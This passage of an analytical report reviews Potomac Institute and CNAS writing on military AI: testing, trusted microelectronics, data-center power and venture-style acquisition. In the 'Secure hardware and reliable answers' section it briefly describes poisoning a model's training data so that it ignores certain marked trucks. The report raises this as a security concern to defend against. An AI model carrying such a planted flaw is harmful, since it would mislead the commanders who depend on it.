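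To make such testing work in practice, CNAS recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't encounter "hidden AI". It wants operators to work with developers from an early stage, when mistakes are cheapest to fix, and the Pentagon to supply shared simulation tools so that each program doesn't have to build its own. It also wants officials to turn ethical principles such as "equitability" into measures that testers can check. CNAS says developers should make systems explainable, because operators may reject even effective tactics if they don't understand them.

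CNAS also suggests adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed systems, partly because no crew is at risk. That is reasonable for a drone on an empty range but would be riskier for software that can reach outside networks, because a failed test could harm organizations not involved in it.

The Institute's publications answer few questions about AI risk, ethics or human control of weapons. Regli offers a way to list what could go wrong before a test begins, but he proposes no performance measures or acceptable error rates for weapons, and he doesn't say who should approve their use. He observes that AI tends to amplify human flaws such as bias, and he is concerned about the owners of copyrighted work, but he doesn't discuss whether it is ever right to let a machine decide to kill someone.

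## What do its webinars and articles say about trusting and buying AI for defense?

In its 2026 webinars, the Institute treated trust in AI mainly as a matter of protecting what AI runs on, such as data, chips, electricity and buildings. Two STEPS articles from March 2024 cover how the Pentagon buys technology in more detail. Ted Glum explains how the Pentagon can get chips it can rely on, and John Wilson wants it to borrow methods from venture capital. Both articles are relevant to AI, though it isn't their subject. The Institute has published much less on how a military buyer should judge whether a model's answers are good enough to act on.

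### The 2026 webinars

The Institute scheduled four webinars for early 2026 under the title "Securing the U.S. Manufacturing Base for Artificial Intelligence". The moderator was Lucian Niemeyer, chief executive of Building Cyber Security and a former assistant secretary of defense. The manufacturing base is mostly data centers, which the Institute described as producing "the tokens of a digital age". Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

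Much of the series concerned the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program. In *The Genesis Mission*, Spears (2026) writes that the program aims to double the productivity of American research with AI and to counter new threats faster than adversaries can.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Speakers besides Niemeyer | What the Institute published afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Trust in AI technology | Igor Jablokov, founder and chairman of the AI company Pryon | Six highlights |
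| February 19 | Data centers for the Genesis Mission | John Moura, a director at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Josh Mendelsohn, partner at Hangar | Seven highlights |
| March 26 | AI business models and energy | Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; Emmanuel Daniel, a vice president at the solar company Q Cells North America; Josh Simon, executive director of Empire AI; Moura | The list of speakers |
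| April 23 | The AI supply chain | Ron Nussle Jr., president of ICT Group Consulting; Major General Edward Vaughn of the Air Force, head of the Joint Production Accelerator Cell and the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell | The February highlights again |

The January session took place, though perhaps not as planned. The Potomac Institute announced it as a webinar with a registration link, but its later summary, *Securing Trust in AI Technology*, describes a "private, closed-door session". Separate highlights exist for the February session, so it very probably took place too.

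The evidence for the last two sessions is weaker. For March, the Potomac Institute's *The AI Energy Crisis* names the panel but gives no highlights. For April, the institute's *The Imperative for a Resilient AI Manufacturing Supply Chain* repeats the February highlights word for word, probably by mistake, since all seven are about data centers and their power and none covers chip factories or raw materials. The lack of April highlights is unfortunate because Vaughn was the only serving officer on the panels, and his job is to speed up military production and purchasing.

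According to the Potomac Institute's *The Physics of AI*, the February panel's main conclusion was that electricity limits the growth of AI more than anything else. Newer computers draw much more power in the same space, and the grid has too little in reserve. Data centers could generate electricity on site, possibly from small nuclear reactors in the long term. The highlights also mention land shortages, public opposition and state bans on new construction.

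One of the panel's ideas was a national classification of data centers by what they do. The Institute doesn't explain the purpose, but one use would be to decide which centers keep power in a shortage. A center that supports missile defense could then stay on while one that generates advertisements shuts down. On-site generation would also help, although a center with its own gas turbines still depends on fuel deliveries.

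There is little public record of earlier events. In late 2025 the Potomac Institute described a series called "The Future of...", on subjects from AI and quantum computing to human spaceflight, but named no speakers and gave no dates. It was also reviving a set of talks with leaders of the semiconductor industry. Its other webinar series of 2026, with the defense website War on the Rocks, had eight scheduled sessions on economic statecraft (the use of economic power for national security), none of them about military AI. Buss was to speak at the session on combining government intelligence with business intelligence.

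### Secure hardware and reliable answers

In its January highlights, the Potomac Institute called trust "the central strategic problem for AI". Some of its supporting points address physical weaknesses, such as those in building security, power supply and hardware manufacturing. Others call for domestic production and for backups that work without AI. The speakers also discussed protecting data. An enemy who steals a model's data, cuts its power or tampers with its chips can defeat it without finding a flaw in the model.

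But a secure system can still be wrong. Suppose a drone has a genuine chip, and nobody has altered its software or training data. Its developers trained it on photographs of military vehicles taken in summer, and in winter it mistakes a snow-covered harvester for a missile launcher. The developers needed to test the model in snow; a better-guarded factory would not have prevented the mistake, because the chip did every calculation correctly.

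Securing the training data protects a model from sabotage. An enemy who can alter the data may be able to teach the model to make particular mistakes, such as ignoring trucks with a certain marking. But security doesn't fix accidental gaps in the data, like the missing winter photographs.

Two of the January highlights do concern behavior. One is that AI depends heavily on context, so users should deploy it for specific purposes. The other is that a person should be kept in the loop. Both are good advice for the drone, since a commander who knew its developers had tested it only in summer could keep it out of a winter campaign. But the highlights don't explain how to find out where a model does and doesn't work. CNAS and the Pentagon's own directive describe testing for this purpose.

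Rindha Sudhini, an undergraduate intern at the Institute, addressed trust in a model's answers more directly in the March 2024 issue of its journal. Sudhini wrote about a civilian problem, the slow handling of Freedom of Information Act requests. Most AI systems cannot explain their outputs, Sudhini wrote, so using them to make government more open could instead reduce public trust. Sudhini suggested having AI pick out records for people to analyze rather than make important decisions. Hollan and Hummel propose the same division of labor for military warnings.

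### Three things the military needs from a chip

Glum ran the Defense Microelectronics Activity, the Pentagon office that secures chips for weapons, from its creation in 1996 until 2018. He had joined the Potomac Institute's board of directors by the time it published his *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (2024). According to Hummel's introduction, the Institute had done much of its earlier work on secure chips with Glum while he was still in government. So he is recommending the expansion of a program he used to run, in the journal of an organization that worked with him on it, though he also knows the program's history better than almost anyone.

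Glum argues that the military needs three things from its chips:

- Accessibility means getting the right chips when they are needed, including in a war, when the Pentagon may have to build many weapons quickly. Its orders are small, so commercial manufacturers often delay or refuse them. Weapons also stay in service long after manufacturers have stopped making their chips.
- Integrity means that a chip does its intended job and nothing else. A saboteur might add a switch that disables it, or a hidden channel that sends out data.
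- Confidentiality means that rivals cannot learn how a chip works or what it is for. Sometimes even the type of chip would tell them something useful about the weapon.

These needs can conflict. Export rules keep specifications away from foreign companies, but they can also stop a contractor from telling a supplier what the contractor wants. Contractors then look elsewhere, or buy through layers of intermediaries that hide the chip's purpose. Glum thinks the rules sometimes do more harm than good to military purchasing. Checking where parts come from is already hard, since some suppliers are five to twenty levels below the main contractor.

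The government has tried several ways of getting chips it can trust. National Semiconductor once ran a government plant on secured federal property, but the plant became obsolete and was too expensive to upgrade without commercial customers. In 2004 the intelligence agencies began the Trusted Foundry program, under which the government paid IBM for guaranteed access to an advanced commercial plant and for extra security. Around 2007 the Defense Microelectronics Activity started accrediting other companies, including those that design, package and test chips.

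The arrangement depended on business decisions that the Pentagon did not control. Around 2014 IBM paid another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, to take over its unprofitable plants. GlobalFoundries had major investors from the United Arab Emirates, so the US government required a separate board of approved American citizens for the part of the company that held the contracts. In 2018 GlobalFoundries decided not to develop manufacturing processes smaller than 12 nanometers, because doing so would have cost billions of dollars. Processes with smaller numbers are generally newer and fit more circuitry on a chip. The program could still supply older chips, but it no longer had a trusted source of the most advanced ones, which by then came mainly from Taiwan and South Korea.

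Glum never mentions AI, but this gap affects AI more than it affects most military electronics. A radio or a missile's steering system may work well for decades with an old chip, but large AI models need the newest chips to run at a reasonable speed and cost.

### Would accreditation close the gap?

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip plants in the United States. Glum supports the act but points out that a chip made in America may still contain defects or spyware. He proposes expanding the existing program run by the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), and calls the larger version TAPO 2.0.

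The new office would set "tiers of trust" for different uses and place security checks inside commercial plants, so the Pentagon would not have to pay for its own plant. It would also combine more small orders, as the program already does by putting chips for several projects on one wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips.

Glum also wants the government to require new plants that receive CHIPS Act money to be accredited. He would let the office accredit companies in more allied countries. Under the rules he describes, a company must be owned and located in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which excludes the Asian firms that lead the industry.

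Glum's most far-reaching recommendation is to require accredited chips in critical infrastructure, such as cloud services, banking and the power grid. Many AI models run in the cloud, so the rule could cover much of civilian AI, although he presents it as a matter of national security and a way to enlarge the market for trusted parts. Cloud companies could not have met the requirement in 2024, because the program had no accredited source of chips below 12 nanometers. Glum does not estimate what the rule would cost them or how long it would take to phase in.

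The main evidence for the program is that in more than 15 years nobody has found a malicious part from any of its accredited suppliers, of which there were 81 when Glum wrote. This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a well-made hidden circuit is difficult to detect and Glum gives no figure for suppliers outside the program. If tampering is rare everywhere, finding none would be unsurprising even without accreditation. The stronger argument is that approving suppliers before production is cheaper and faster than inspecting every finished chip, which Glum says could delay a weapon by years.

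### Buying like a venture capitalist

Wilson, a senior fellow at the Institute, has started companies and worked as a venture investor. In *Applying Lessons from the Commercial Innovation System to the National Security Innovation Base* (2024), from the same issue of the Institute's journal, he writes that typical government contracting takes too long and that the Pentagon should learn from the system that turns start-ups into large companies.

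In that system, venture capital funds buy shares in risky young firms. Accelerators such as Y Combinator coach groups of founders and give them a little money. The armed forces have already copied much of this. Every service runs accelerators, such as the Air Force's AFWERX, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) pays commercial firms to build prototypes. The Office of Strategic Capital, created in 2022, is meant to attract private money to important technologies.

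Wilson's figures for DIU give a rough idea of how well this works. By late 2022, DIU had made 359 prototype awards. About one in seven, or 52, had led to follow-on contracts with military customers, though some of the newer prototypes had had little time to succeed. Only 16 had become programs of record (established programs with their own place in the Pentagon's budget). DIU also reported $30 billion in private investment alongside its work, but Wilson does not estimate how much of that investors would have spent anyway.

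The article's best example of faster buying is an electric vehicle program that DARPA began in 1993. DARPA used "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual contracting rules. It paid teams every quarter if they had reached their milestones, closed failing projects quickly and moved the unspent money to the next priority. Wilson founded and directed one of the groups in the program, so he is describing his own work. He says the program helped prepare the way for today's electric cars, but admits that the United States may have been slow to profit from the technology.

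To spread such methods, Wilson recommends several changes:

- DARPA could try dropping the rule that makes companies share the cost of research under other transactions, since basic research may not earn anything for years.
- The government should make it easier to guarantee loans to companies that build hardware and need expensive factories.
- Budgets for innovation programs should rise steadily, because sudden increases attract political attacks.
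- Managers should measure the military capabilities that result, and not simply count grants and contracts.
- Staff should be able to abandon a failing project without damaging their careers.

### How a military buyer differs

Wilson recognizes that military and commercial markets differ, but he spends more time on what they share. Venture investors can afford many failures because a rare success pays for them. In his example, an early fund put $70,000 into the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in 1957, and its stake was worth $35.5 million in 1969. (He puts the growth at 330 percent a year, but over 12 years it is about 68 percent.) The Pentagon cannot average its results this way, because an excellent drone does not make up for a missile defense system that fails.

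"Failing fast" is good advice for prototypes but bad for weapons in use. A software company can release an unfinished product, watch how customers use it and fix it the next week, but a military buyer may not learn how a weapon performs against a real enemy until a war begins. Military suppliers also have fewer customers, so a start-up whose product only armies want may run out of money while it waits for Congress to pass a budget.

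Wilson mentions AI only in passing. He cites an AI accelerator that the Air Force runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he quotes the 2022 National Defense Strategy, in which the Pentagon planned to be a "fast follower" of commercial companies in fields including trusted AI and autonomy. But his argument for speed is especially strong for AI, because a model can fall far behind its rivals in the time it takes to negotiate an ordinary contract.

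Speed also creates a problem, because a developer may replace a model every few months and each new version can make different mistakes. Wilson does not discuss the questions a buyer would then have to settle: who pays for new tests, whether the old version stays available, and what happens if the new one is better on average but worse at the task the military cares about.

His advice could also conflict with Glum's. Suppose a start-up builds a targeting aid for drones in six months, using the best commercial chip it can buy. The prototype works, and the Army wants thousands. If the program requires accredited chips and no accredited plant makes one that advanced, the Army can ask the Office of the Secretary of Defense for a waiver, or the start-up can redesign the product around an older chip. That chip may be too slow for the original model, so the engineers switch to a smaller model that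 recognizes fewer vehicles. Although the Army would trust the accredited chip more, it would have less reason to rely on the model's answers and would need to repeat the tests before using the product.
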